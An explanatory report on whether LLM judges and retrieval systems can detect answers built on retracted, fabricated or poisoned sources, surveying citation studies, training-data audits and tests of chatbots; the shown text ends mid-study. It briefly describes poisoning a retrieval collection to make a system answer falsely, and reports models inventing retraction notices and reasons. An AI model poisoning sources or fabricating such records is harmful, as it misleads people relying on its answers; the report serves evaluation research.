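# Can automated judges detect reasoning that rests on retracted or corrupted sources?

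## What an automated judge checks, and why a retracted source can pass

An automated judge is a language model or other program that grades an answer or reports what is wrong with it. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, produce training data and check answers before users see them. Human experts remain the standard for this work, but their time is prohibitively expensive, according to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026). So developers give a capable language model written judging instructions and have it evaluate other models' output.

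Many of those answers rest on documents, some of which are corrupted. A source is corrupted if readers should not rely on it because a journal has retracted it, it is fraudulent or invented, or somebody has poisoned it. An attacker poisons a document by placing it in a collection, or altering it there, so that a system retrieving it gives a false answer. An answer can report a corrupted source accurately, and whether a judge detects the corruption depends on what the judge receives and what its instructions ask it to compare.

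### What the judge receives

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises a survey by Li and colleagues that treats a judge as a function. Its inputs are the item to grade, the criteria, a choice between grading one item and comparing several, and optionally a reference to grade against. It returns a result, such as a score or a label, and sometimes an explanation and suggestions for improvement. There is no separate input for where the reference came from or what has happened to it since. A developer could include that information in the reference, but would have to think of doing so.

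The reference is often a handful of retrieved passages. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents relevant to a question and writes its answer from them. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built one on 947 laws, standards and other documents about AI policy, cut into 7,893 passages. For each question, the system gave the twenty closest-matching passages to a language model, which wrote the answer. When the collection lacked a recent policy, the search often returned a related but outdated one, and the model could then give a confident but wrong answer based on it.

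A grounding check tests whether the retrieved documents support the claims in an answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, since a hearer can calculate his age from the two dates.

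The definition deliberately excludes whether *P* is right. Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to other measures, declined to judge whether statements were factual, and noted that a working system might choose its sources for their trustworthiness. That division is sensible, provided somebody also checks the sources.

The faithfulness score measures grounding as the share of an answer's claims that follow from the retrieved text. Ragas, a widely used RAG testing toolkit, computes it by splitting the answer into individual claims and checking whether the text supports each one, as its documentation page *Faithfulness* explains.

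Faithfulness score = (claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

In the toolkit's example, the retrieved text describes Albert Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer being scored is that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The text supports only one of the answer's two claims, the country but not the date, so the score is 1/2, or 0.5.

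Imagine that a journal has retracted a trial of a blood-pressure drug because the investigators invented half of the patients. A RAG system retrieves an old copy and answers that the trial enrolled 400 patients, half of them took the drug for twelve weeks, their blood pressure fell by 12 points more than in the placebo group, and nobody dropped out because of side effects. All four claims match the paper, so the answer scores 4/4, or 1.0, the highest possible score. If the system added the true and important claim that the journal has since retracted the trial, nothing in the old copy would support it, so the metric, applied as written, would penalise the warning by lowering the score to 4/5.

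Faithfulness and correctness can move in opposite directions in real systems too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, worked with public records of software vulnerabilities, more than 30,000 of which have changed in the past decade. In their table of results a plain RAG system scored 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.28 for correctness, while a version with better retrieval scored 0.49 and 0.83. (The paper's introduction seems to swap the two measures, so the exact figures call for some caution.)

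### Retraction, correction and expression of concern

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says retracted articles should stay public. In *Scientific Misconduct*, it asks journals to label them as retracted in every form, including the abstract, full text and PDF.

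A correction is a milder remedy than a retraction. Under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal that finds an error of fact publishes a notice of the changes and posts a new version of the article. Even a miscalculation that runs through a whole paper requires only a correction if the direction and meaning of the results do not change.

An expression of concern is a warning that an editor issues while the facts are unsettled. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, published separate guidance on these warnings in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reported that COPE recommends one when the doubts are serious and credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between correction and retraction. The warning may end in a correction, a retraction, or no change, or it may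 stay in place.

A retraction does not by itself show whether a paper's problem was fraud or honest error. ICMJE counts fabricating and falsifying data as misconduct, along with plagiarism and deliberately hiding relevant interests, but honest mistakes can lead to retraction too. COPE's 2020 guidance listed miscalculation and experimental error as grounds for retraction alongside fabrication. It also included several grounds that have little to do with whether the findings are true, such as duplicate publication and copyright infringement. The 2025 revision covers paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent research papers, more fully. ICMJE also allows a journal to retract a paper and republish a corrected version if the error was unintentional and the underlying science appears valid.

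The public label often omits the reason for a retraction. The US National Library of Medicine and other indexers do not separate articles with honest errors from those involving misconduct, according to *Correcting the Literature*, a guide from the Council of Science Editors. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some notices contain little beyond the fact of the retraction. It is useful for a judge to know that a paper's editors or authors withdrew it, but that fact alone may give the judge no information about which sentences are false.

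### Dependence, status and content

To catch an answer that rests on a corrupted source, a judge would have to determine whether the answer depends on the source, whether the source has a bad status, such as a retraction, and whether its content is wrong.

An answer depends on a source to the extent that it would change without that source. An answer about aspirin might cite five trials, one of them retracted, and reach the same conclusion from the other four. Another might cite nothing retracted in its final sentence but take its only figure from a retracted trial earlier in the reasoning. Journal editors already face the same question with human authors. Under the criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, editors may retract a systematic review if its conclusions rely on retracted or corrected work, so a passing mention would not be enough.

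A paper can be retracted for a reason unrelated to the accuracy of its findings, as the licensing disputes over the Morisky Medication Adherence Scale show. The scale is a questionnaire that measures whether patients take their drugs as prescribed, and its creator, Donald Morisky, has charged researchers large sums to use it. Retraction Watch's *Papers continue to face retractions for failure to license pricy tool* counted at least nine retractions over licensing. One of the notices, Rehman, Siddiqui and Karim (2019), in *Retraction*, withdrew a study of heart-failure patients because it had used the scale without a licence. A missing licence does not make a patient count false. However, in 2023 a journal retracted the paper that described the longer version of the scale, after a critic claimed that it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Studies that used the scale may well be weak, but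 that is not the reason given in the licensing notices.

Mass retractions produce the same mismatch. Chescheir told Retraction Watch that when a publisher withdraws hundreds of papers at once because of organised fraud, authors who had no part in the fraud may have their papers retracted too. COPE now recommends that editors offer a fresh review of such papers before publishing the retraction notices.

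An article can also contain invented content without any notice on its record. This was true for up to 25 years of case reports in *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society. Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* recounts that the journal had run these short reports since 2000, each followed by "learning points" with statistics and clinical observations. The articles did not disclose that the patients were fictional. In 2026, after *The New Yorker* reported a co-author's admission about one of the cases, the journal added a disclaimer to 138 of the reports. It issued the disclaimers as corrections, so a search for retracted papers would still miss them.

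Even an invented case report can contain correct medical facts. The editor-in-chief, Joan Robinson, said in AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction* that all or nearly all the cases concerned well-recognised conditions, such as congenital syphilis. An answer that took a general fact about syphilis from one of these articles could be correct, but one that counted the baby as a real patient would be false.

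### The same text before and after a retraction

A more serious case resembles the fictional one that the *New Yorker* article mentioned, about an infant with signs of opioid exposure through breast milk. In 2006 *The Lancet* published a report of a newborn who died after the mother took codeine, a painkiller that the body converts into morphine. The figures were widely repeated. A 2018 European review, *Update of the Scientific Opinion on opium alkaloids in poppy seeds*, gave 87 nanograms of morphine per millilitre in the mother's milk and 70 in the infant's blood, compared with 10 to 12 in newborns who receive morphine for pain. Global News' *Lancet retracts study linking infant's death to codeine in breast milk* (2026) reports that the journal said on 21 November 2026 that it had retracted the report, because an inquiry by the Hospital for Sick Children had found that the report omitted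 key data.

A content-only judge evaluates a source by its text, without looking up its status or origin. Its verdict *V* depends on the text *T* and the criteria *C*, so *V* = *f*(*T*, *C*). A retraction changes the journal's records but not a stored copy of the text. If the same judge reads a stored copy of the 2006 text the day before a retraction and again the day after, using the same criteria, its verdict must be the same.

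Language models choose their words with some randomness, so a judge may give different verdicts on different runs. That only moves the argument from verdicts to probabilities. If the judge objects to the paper with probability *p* after the retraction, it objected with probability *p* before. Suppose a developer tunes it to report "retracted" more often. It will then catch more retracted papers and will raise exactly as many more false alarms on the same papers while they were still in good standing. (A false alarm is a finding of fault against a sound source or a correct answer; here, the fault is a retraction that has not happened.)

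Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, ran a similar comparison using internet technical standards. They wrote answers that cite a replaced standard, then paired each answer with two versions of the question, one dated after the replacement and one dated before it. The answer is correct only for the earlier date. However well a judge reads the text, if it ignores dates it will give both versions the same verdict and must get one of them wrong.

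The argument holds only if the retraction leaves the text that reaches the judge unchanged. If a journal stamps the word "retracted" on a PDF and the RAG system fetches the stamped copy, the text has changed. But systems store old copies, and they split documents into passages. In the policy collection of Mathur and colleagues, passages averaged 226 words. A stamp on the first page of a paper would be missing from most passages of that length unless the developer attached it to each one.

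The argument concerns a source's status and does not prove that a reader cannot find false content in the text. The codeine report is a good reason to think that a reader sometimes can. Before the retraction, *Codeine and Metabolite Concentrations in the Breastfed Neonate*, a paper from May 2026, noted that numerous investigators had questioned whether so high a morphine level was feasible, and that there was some doubt about whether the report itself was true. A judge that raised the same objection years earlier would have been right. Competent fraud is harder to detect, because if someone invents plausible data and writes them up as an honest team would, the text can be one that a genuine study might equally have produced.

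That leaves three ways round the limit: the model's memory, visible faults in the text, and outside records.

Memory helps if the judge's training material included the retraction notice or news about it. In the notation above, new training changes *f* but not *T*. Memory cannot help with retractions that came after training ended, and it seems to be weak even for earlier ones. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found that three models working offline classified most of a set of high-profile retracted articles as unretracted.

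Some faults are visible in a paper's content, such as a drug level too high for the dose, duplicated images, or totals that do not match their rows. A judge that checks for these faults can find them years before a retraction notice appears, but it cannot discover a missing licence.

Outside records give the judge new information, including provenance metadata, which are machine-readable facts about a document such as its publisher, date, version and retraction status. Source reputation, or evidence about reliability drawn from who published a document and what it is linked to, can supplement these records. A judge with a correct and current record can distinguish a document before its retraction from the same document afterward. But any gaps in the record also limit the judge. As Shah and colleagues point out, a record that lacks an entry for a replaced document in effect lists that document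 as current. While the Canadian case reports carried no disclaimer, a status check would have found nothing wrong with any of the 138.

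## How retracted papers keep being cited and enter AI systems

A judge that never looks up a source's status might still detect a retraction if later papers that cite the source mention it. Researchers, working mostly in biomedicine, have found that for ordinary papers, later citations mention the retraction about one time in twenty.

### Citing a paper without mentioning its retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and searched about two million full-text articles for citations of them. They found 48,134 citation contexts, meaning sentences or table cells that contain such a citation. To give authors time to learn of a retraction, they counted a context as post-retraction only if the citing article appeared after the calendar year of the retraction notice. Of the 13,252 post-retraction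 contexts, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

To find acknowledgements, the researchers used a computer to search for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn" in the citing sentence or the five sentences on either side, and for articles that cited the retraction notice itself. They then read every hit, since biomedical articles also discuss withdrawal symptoms. If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all of its citations of that paper as acknowledging it, which raises the figure. The search could also have missed warnings in unusual wording, which would lower it. Counting each pair of citing article and retracted paper once gives a similar figure, 422 of 9,405, or 4.5%.

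Authors also cited the retracted papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider take this as a sign that the papers kept serving the same purposes. This evidence is indirect, because a citation in an introduction may be a passing mention. The 5.4% figure also does not show how many of the other articles depended on the retracted result.

Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, found a similar rate in research on microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. The field is full of paper-mill work. Of the 478 articles that cited any of 87 sampled papers after their retraction, 19 (4.0%) noted the retraction. More than half of the 478 appeared within about a year of the retraction notice, so some were probably written before it came out. But 14 research articles cited a retracted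 paper in their methods, for data analysis or to build a model, and one of them put the retracted data into a new analysis.

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial in which a diet rich in omega-3 fats appeared to reduce inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The journal retracted it in 2008 because one of the authors had falsified data. According to Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier work, researchers later read 112 publications that cited the trial after its retraction. Only five mentioned the retraction, and members of the team tracing the citations had written three of those. Of the 107 that did not mention it (96% of the 112), 44 described the trial's methods or results.

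The team also examined publications that cited 35 of those 44 descriptions. In 23 cases, the text relied on information that seemed to come from the falsified trial, without citing it. An Irish nutrition shop, for instance, told athletes that COPD patients sometimes receive omega-3 fats to help control inflammation, citing a review that had reported the falsified results. A judge could check every reference on the shop's page against a list of retractions and still miss the trial, because the page does not cite it.

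### Falling citations and famous retractions

Retraction reduces citations but does not stop them. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as the unretracted papers. They drew 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second, when they still collected about two citations each.

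Zhu and colleagues concluded that retraction was not associated with fewer citations, but their figures are mixed. Their 87 retracted papers and 1,620 controls did not differ significantly in citations after retraction. The two groups did differ in how their citations changed, with the retracted papers having lower odds of gaining more citations after retraction than before (odds ratio 0.62). Mohasel Arjomandi's sample is more than a hundred times larger, so it is better evidence on whether citations fall on average.

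Some of the remaining citations may do little harm, because a paper retracted for plagiarism may well report a true finding. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) describes earlier research which found that papers retracted for plagiarism attract more later citations than papers retracted for falsified or fabricated data.

Works that cite a retracted paper generally don't mention the retraction. The best-known exception is a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which purported to link the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, a partial retraction, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. For *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019), Suelzer, Deal and colleagues read 1,153 works that cited it. Between 2005 and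 2010, 38.2% of the citing works noted the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% noted the partial or full retraction, and in 2018 alone, 54 of 61 (88.5%) did.

Many of these authors cited the paper to criticise it, so its high citation count partly reflects warnings about it. Suelzer and colleagues classed 72.7% of all citing works as negative, and some critics had objected to the small sample long before the full retraction. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) found that citations of the paper kept rising over twenty years, as did the share acknowledging the retraction. Many of those citations were in general discussions that left the medical details aside.

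Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier study in which 95 of 200 citations of two notorious retracted Covid-19 papers acknowledged the retraction.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) uses a model from epidemiology to test an explanation, proposed by LaCroix and colleagues in 2021, for why retractions work better when a finding is well known. Everyone in the model starts out neutral. People who meet the false finding come to believe it, and believers who later hear of the retraction stop believing it. News of the retraction passes only to people who already hold the false belief, because people are assumed to share what is relevant to their listeners, and a retraction means little to someone who has never heard of the paper. People also stop passing things on after a while. If few people know of the finding, news of the retraction stops spreading before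 it reaches every believer. Oddly, a late retraction works better in the model than an early one, because by then more people know of the finding.

The model leaves out a lot, including scientists who doubt the finding from the start, so Memon, West and O'Connor used it only to generate predictions. They matched 5,256 retracted papers to unretracted ones from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. Over the next five years, the most-cited retracted papers lost the most citations compared with their matches. They also drew more attention in news and social media around the time of the retraction.

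The evidence is weaker for proportional losses. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than papers with one to eight, but papers in between did not differ significantly from either group. Memon and colleagues left out papers retracted in bulk or after 2015, so their results do not cover the paper-mill retractions of the 2020s.

Most retracted papers are obscure. Half of those in Hsiao and Schneider's collection received at most two citations after the year they were retracted, and three quarters received at most six.

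Authors can also miss a retraction because of the software they use. When Suelzer and colleagues wrote in 2019, PubMed showed a clear banner on a retracted paper but left its title unchanged. Once a researcher downloaded the record into a reference manager, only the publication-type field still showed the retraction, and it was easy to overlook. A researcher who saved the record before the retraction might see no sign of it.

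### Retracted papers in training data

Retracted papers also reach language models directly, through training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for them in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers that is part of a larger training corpus called Dolma. Gracia searched by title and year for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. After correcting for false matches, Gracia estimated that the collection contains about 12,200 of them, or roughly one in three. Among health and biology papers, the share is nearly half.

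In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in peS2o. A model trained only on this collection would have nothing to distinguish most of these papers from ordinary science. Developers normally add other text, such as web pages, which may report some of the retractions. But that text is most likely to cover the better-known cases, and Thelwall found that models working from memory did badly even on those.

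The presence of a retracted paper in a corpus does not prove that a model learned anything false from it. The retraction notices for the matched papers cite errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, paper mills or manipulated peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7% (one notice can give several reasons). Gracia also says that the study does not trace any model's answers back to the datasets. The study's most hopeful result is that, on EU law, larger models nearly always chose the corrected version of a passage once dates and labels identified it.

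A separate part of the study measured citations with OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in the index. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, however, and one paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 such citations.

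Gracia set a pass mark for each of the study's checks in advance, and several failed. The title search got only 25 of 30 test cases right, which was below its pass mark. Gracia kept the search rule and measured its error rate on 150 new cases, 145 of which were correct. Gracia could not count citations inside peS2o because the collection keeps almost no reference lists. A check of how later works used the retracted papers confirmed only 24 of 32 citations, against a pass mark of 28, mainly because publishers' websites blocked access. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results, but Gracia presents these as individual cases and makes no estimate from them.

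Another limitation of the study is that Anthropic's model Claude did all the reading and classifying, and the work was checked in other sessions of the same model, so an error that Claude makes consistently could pass every check. A law student reviewed some of the legal examples, but nobody reviewed the scientific ones. The 53% figure comes from dates and links in a database, so it depends less on Claude's reading than the 79% figure does, but both would be worth repeating with human readers. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses.

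### The number of retracted papers

The Retraction Watch database, a public list of retraction notices, held 62,735 retracted papers on 30 October 2026, by Mohasel Arjomandi's count. Retractions peaked at 13,210 in 2023. Paper mills explain much of the rise. Retractions for paper-mill reasons went from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023, about half of that year's total. Large batches were still arriving in October 2026, when one journal retracted 119 papers amid investigations into suspected paper-mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

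Mohasel Arjomandi found that the database omits 3,205 papers that PubMed marks as retracted, and that three quarters of these have notices from 2024 or later. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* gives a much larger total, more than 130,000 records since 2000, but RetractBASE includes withdrawn publications and gathers records from many more sources.

Retracted papers are a small share of the scientific literature. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and an annual rate that passed 20 per 10,000 in 2022. Rates vary widely between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi.

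Oppenlaender argues that a publisher's retraction rate reflects both how much misconduct there is and how willing the publisher is to act on it. A low rate therefore does not prove that the publisher's papers are sound. The computing society ACM, for example, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to one incident. It also keeps an archive of removed works that outsiders cannot inspect.

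Retractions also take time. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, reviewed 335 retracted articles about AI and found a median of 550 days between publication and retraction. The slowest took more than seven years. Before its retraction, each article looked like any other in the records, so a RAG system or a training corpus could include it, and a check for retractions would find nothing.

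### How often a judge will meet such a source

Suppose a RAG system retrieves twenty papers at random to answer a question. If a share *r* of all papers has some fault, the chance that at least one of the twenty has it is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰. The table applies this formula to the publishers' retraction rates and to two figures from Mohasel Arjomandi for papers that cite retracted work.

| Kind of paper | Share of papers | Chance of at least one in twenty |
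|---|---|---|
| Retracted, at Elsevier's rate | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Retracted, at Hindawi's rate | 3.2% | 48% |
| Biomedical, cites a paper in a year after its retraction | 0.5% | 10% |
| Biomedical, cites a paper retracted by January 2024 | 2.1% | 35% |

The last two rows differ because most of the 2.1% reflects citations that predate the retractions. Both figures are probably too low, since the citation data lack some reference lists and 17% of retracted papers could not be matched to the data.

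Real systems retrieve papers by topic, so the risk depends heavily on the question. Mohasel Arjomandi found that paper-mill retractions cluster in the citation network, even compared with other papers from the same journals and years. They also cluster by subject. According to Zhu and colleagues, microRNA research accounted for 699 of the 1,026 genetics retractions in the Retraction Watch database for 2022. Someone who asks about a microRNA in lung cancer is likely to face a much higher risk than the first row suggests, and several of the retrieved papers may be bad. For most other questions, retracted papers will be rare.

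Because retracted papers are so rare, false alarms are a serious problem. If 4 of 10,000 papers are retracted, a judge that catches 90% of retracted papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 104 papers, of which only 3 or 4 would be retracted. A developer who tested the same judge on a set where half the papers were retracted would find about 99% of its flags correct.

A judge that does not know a paper was retracted cannot rely on citing papers to reveal it. Hsiao and Schneider collected 48,134 citation contexts for retracted papers, and 72% date from the year of the retraction or earlier. Journals do not normally revise an article when one of its references is retracted. About 95% of the later contexts do not mention the retraction.

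Some of the retraction warnings that authors do write will never reach the judge. Suelzer and colleagues found that 93 of the 493 works that noted a retraction of Wakefield's paper (19%) did so only in the reference list. A RAG system that retrieves a passage from the body of such an article would miss the warning. The warning would also be missing from a corpus like peS2o, where Gracia checked 3,001 papers and found a references section in only three.

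For an ordinary paper, a citation that doesn't mention a retraction gives a judge little evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted. Later citations of retracted papers omit the retraction about 95% of the time, and citations of sound papers have none to mention, so one such citation reduces the odds that the paper is retracted by only about 5%. The same inference would have been much stronger for Wakefield's paper in 2018, when only 7 of 61 citing works failed to mention the retraction. But if an obscure paper-mill study has two later citations, each with an independent 5.4% chance of mentioning the retraction, there is about a 90% chance that neither does.

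## Asking language models about retracted papers, with and without search

When the documents do not reveal a retraction, a judge may still detect it using information from its training or a search. Researchers have tested both, mainly with models from 2024 and 2025, and the results depend heavily on the question. Unlike a direct question about retraction, an ordinary request to grade a paper gives the model no cue to consider whether the paper was retracted.

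### Grading a paper without a question about retraction

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, used a language model to judge research quality. They wanted papers whose problems were likely to appear in the model's training data, so from 56,705 records in the Retraction Watch database and Scopus, a citation index, they picked those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. This left 217 papers with usable abstracts. Journals had retracted or withdrawn about 70% of these outright. The rest had corrections, replacement versions, expressions of concern, or criticism elsewhere, such as on PubPeer, where researchers comment on published papers.

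In September 2024 the team gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with grading guidelines from the UK's national assessment of university research. The top grade is four stars, for "world leading" work. Grades vary from run to run, so the model graded each paper 30 times, producing 6,510 reports. The researchers searched these for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation" and read the matches. No report mentioned a retraction or an error relevant to one. The average grade was at least 2.5 stars for 190 of the papers, and 73% of the papers averaged between three and four stars.

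The model's October 2023 training cutoff explains little, because only eight of the 217 papers received their first serious criticism after that date.

The other 27 papers scored lower, and the model gave plausible reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty. For five of them it mentioned a controversy about the topic. Thelwall and colleagues could not rule out that the model had some information about the retractions and scored these papers lower without mentioning it.

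For two further papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract. Those papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the bottom of the scale. So the model penalised retractions stated in its input, but apparently did not recall retractions from memory.

Mike Thelwall, who led the study, told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the researchers chose not to ask about retraction "because that's not what a user would do". Many developers don't ask their judges about it either. This study suggests that a judge instructed to grade rigour and originality, but not to check for retraction, will not mention it.

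The team then took one main claim from each of 61 retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each claim was true. They skipped papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might well be correct. The model called the claims true in 43.8% of its answers, consistent with research in 9.5%, partly true in 13.0%, and false in 1.1%. The remaining answers described the claims as uncertain, disputed or unsupported.

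The model answered "true" all ten times for twelve claims. One claim it endorsed, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, was certainly false. The species was based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

The model consistently expressed doubt about only five claims. Three concerned Covid-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), where its training data probably included a great deal of criticism or OpenAI may have added safeguards. This matches the pattern in citations, where researchers notice only famous retractions.

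These percentages are hard to interpret because a retracted claim can still be true, and most of the 61 were too specialised for the researchers to check. The study also had no matching claims from sound papers, so it cannot show whether the model was more sceptical of the retracted ones.

### Asking directly, without search

In a study published in April 2026, Thelwall gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the same collection, all retracted before October 2023. He asked the models directly whether each article had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said. The models ran offline, so they could not look anything up.

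OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). GPT-4o-mini identified no retractions in the other study, where it was not asked about them. Asking probably helped, but the two studies used different models, so comparing them does not show how much.

When a model did call a paper retracted, it usually got the details wrong, often naming the wrong journal and nearly always the wrong volume. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper claiming superconductivity at close to room temperature to doubts about reproducibility and fabricated data. The official notice described misreported materials, measurements and data processing, along with concerns about the electrical resistance data. A judge that gives the wrong reason, as Gemma 3 did, may be right that a paper was retracted but still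 mislead someone deciding which of the paper's findings to discard.

When a model wrongly labeled a paper as unretracted, its explanation was often that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. Such answers in effect relied only on the paper's content, although the question was about its retraction status.

The three models tended to identify the same papers. All three flagged 14 of the 161. Had each model flagged its papers independently of the others, the expected number would be:

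161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5

All three models also missed the same 125 papers, compared with the 98 expected by chance. Random guessing could not produce this agreement. Thelwall infers that the models drew on something they had learned, since their training data probably overlap.

But the models could all be guessing from what retracted papers tend to look like, rather than recalling the retractions themselves. A model whose training data lacked the retraction notice might still guess that a paper announcing a near-room-temperature superconductor had been retracted, and the invented reasons fit this explanation. Distinguishing the two would require papers that are just as famous and contested but still in good standing. Thelwall's comparison papers came from eight journals from one publisher, MDPI, and he did not select them for controversy.

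The agreement also limits what a developer can gain from a panel of judges. Between them, the three models flagged 36 different papers, or 22%, only slightly more than the best model flagged alone. Three independent models with the same individual scores would have flagged about 63.

It is still odd that models show so little knowledge of such well-known cases. Thelwall suggests that they may lose information about retractions during training, or store it in a way that a title and abstract seldom retrieve. The explanation is simpler for less famous papers, because most retracted papers in the training collection that Gracia examined appeared without mention of their retraction.

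False accusations were rare. Given titles and abstracts from 34,070 sound papers, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable replies (0.06%). With the full text, they did so in 55 of about 49,000 (0.11%), although almost half of the replies in that test were missing or in the wrong format. Some false accusations were elaborate, such as an entire retraction notice that a model wrote for a sound mathematics paper, with a journal, overlapping publications and a signature from the editor-in-chief. Thelwall doubts that real mistakes in the papers prompted these accusations, because the same models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the sound papers.

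Even a false-alarm rate this low is a problem because retracted papers are so rare. Suppose that 40 of 100,000 papers are retracted. A model that flags 18% of them and 0.06% of the rest would flag about 7 retracted papers and 60 sound ones. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because the 18% comes from papers that Thelwall and colleagues chose for their fame.

### Asking tools that can search

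Many chatbots can now search the web, and some tools search databases of scientific papers before answering. In principle, searching solves the memory problem, since retraction notices are public.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) compared nine AI tools at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. Six were general chatbots and three were made for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus). Between June and September 2025, the team tested the free versions on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited ever and the five most recent as of 23 May 2025. These included Wakefield's vaccine paper and the paper on Morisky's longer medication adherence scale.

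For each paper the researchers asked five questions, removing the word "retracted" from the title:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. Name relevant articles on the same topic.
3. Summarise the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

A tool passed the first three only if it left the paper out or warned that it had been retracted. A vague phrase such as "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning. The researchers asked every question twice to see whether the answers changed.

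| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without warning (of 15) | Answers whose mark changed on repeating (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

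Eight correct out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 75%, so the table does not show that ChatGPT 5 is better than Claude or even ChatGPT 4. The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is harder to attribute to chance. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on stored databases that their makers do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed.

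The scoring helps the tools in topic overviews, because a tool that fails to find the retracted paper gets the same mark as one that finds it and rejects it. Copilot's low count in the second column might reflect either. The team later gave the tools keywords for comparable sound papers, and the tools found the right paper in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions.

A bigger weakness is that the team asked the fourth and fifth questions only about retracted papers. A tool that called every paper retracted would have answered the fourth question correctly every time, and the wording of the fifth already assumes the paper was retracted. So the study measures how often tools miss a retraction, but not how often they wrongly call a paper retracted.

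A study led by Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil measured both. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list included the 50 most cited retracted papers of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's ranking of authors by number of retractions, and his 50 most cited papers still in good standing. The other 32 were by different people listed as "J. Boldt".

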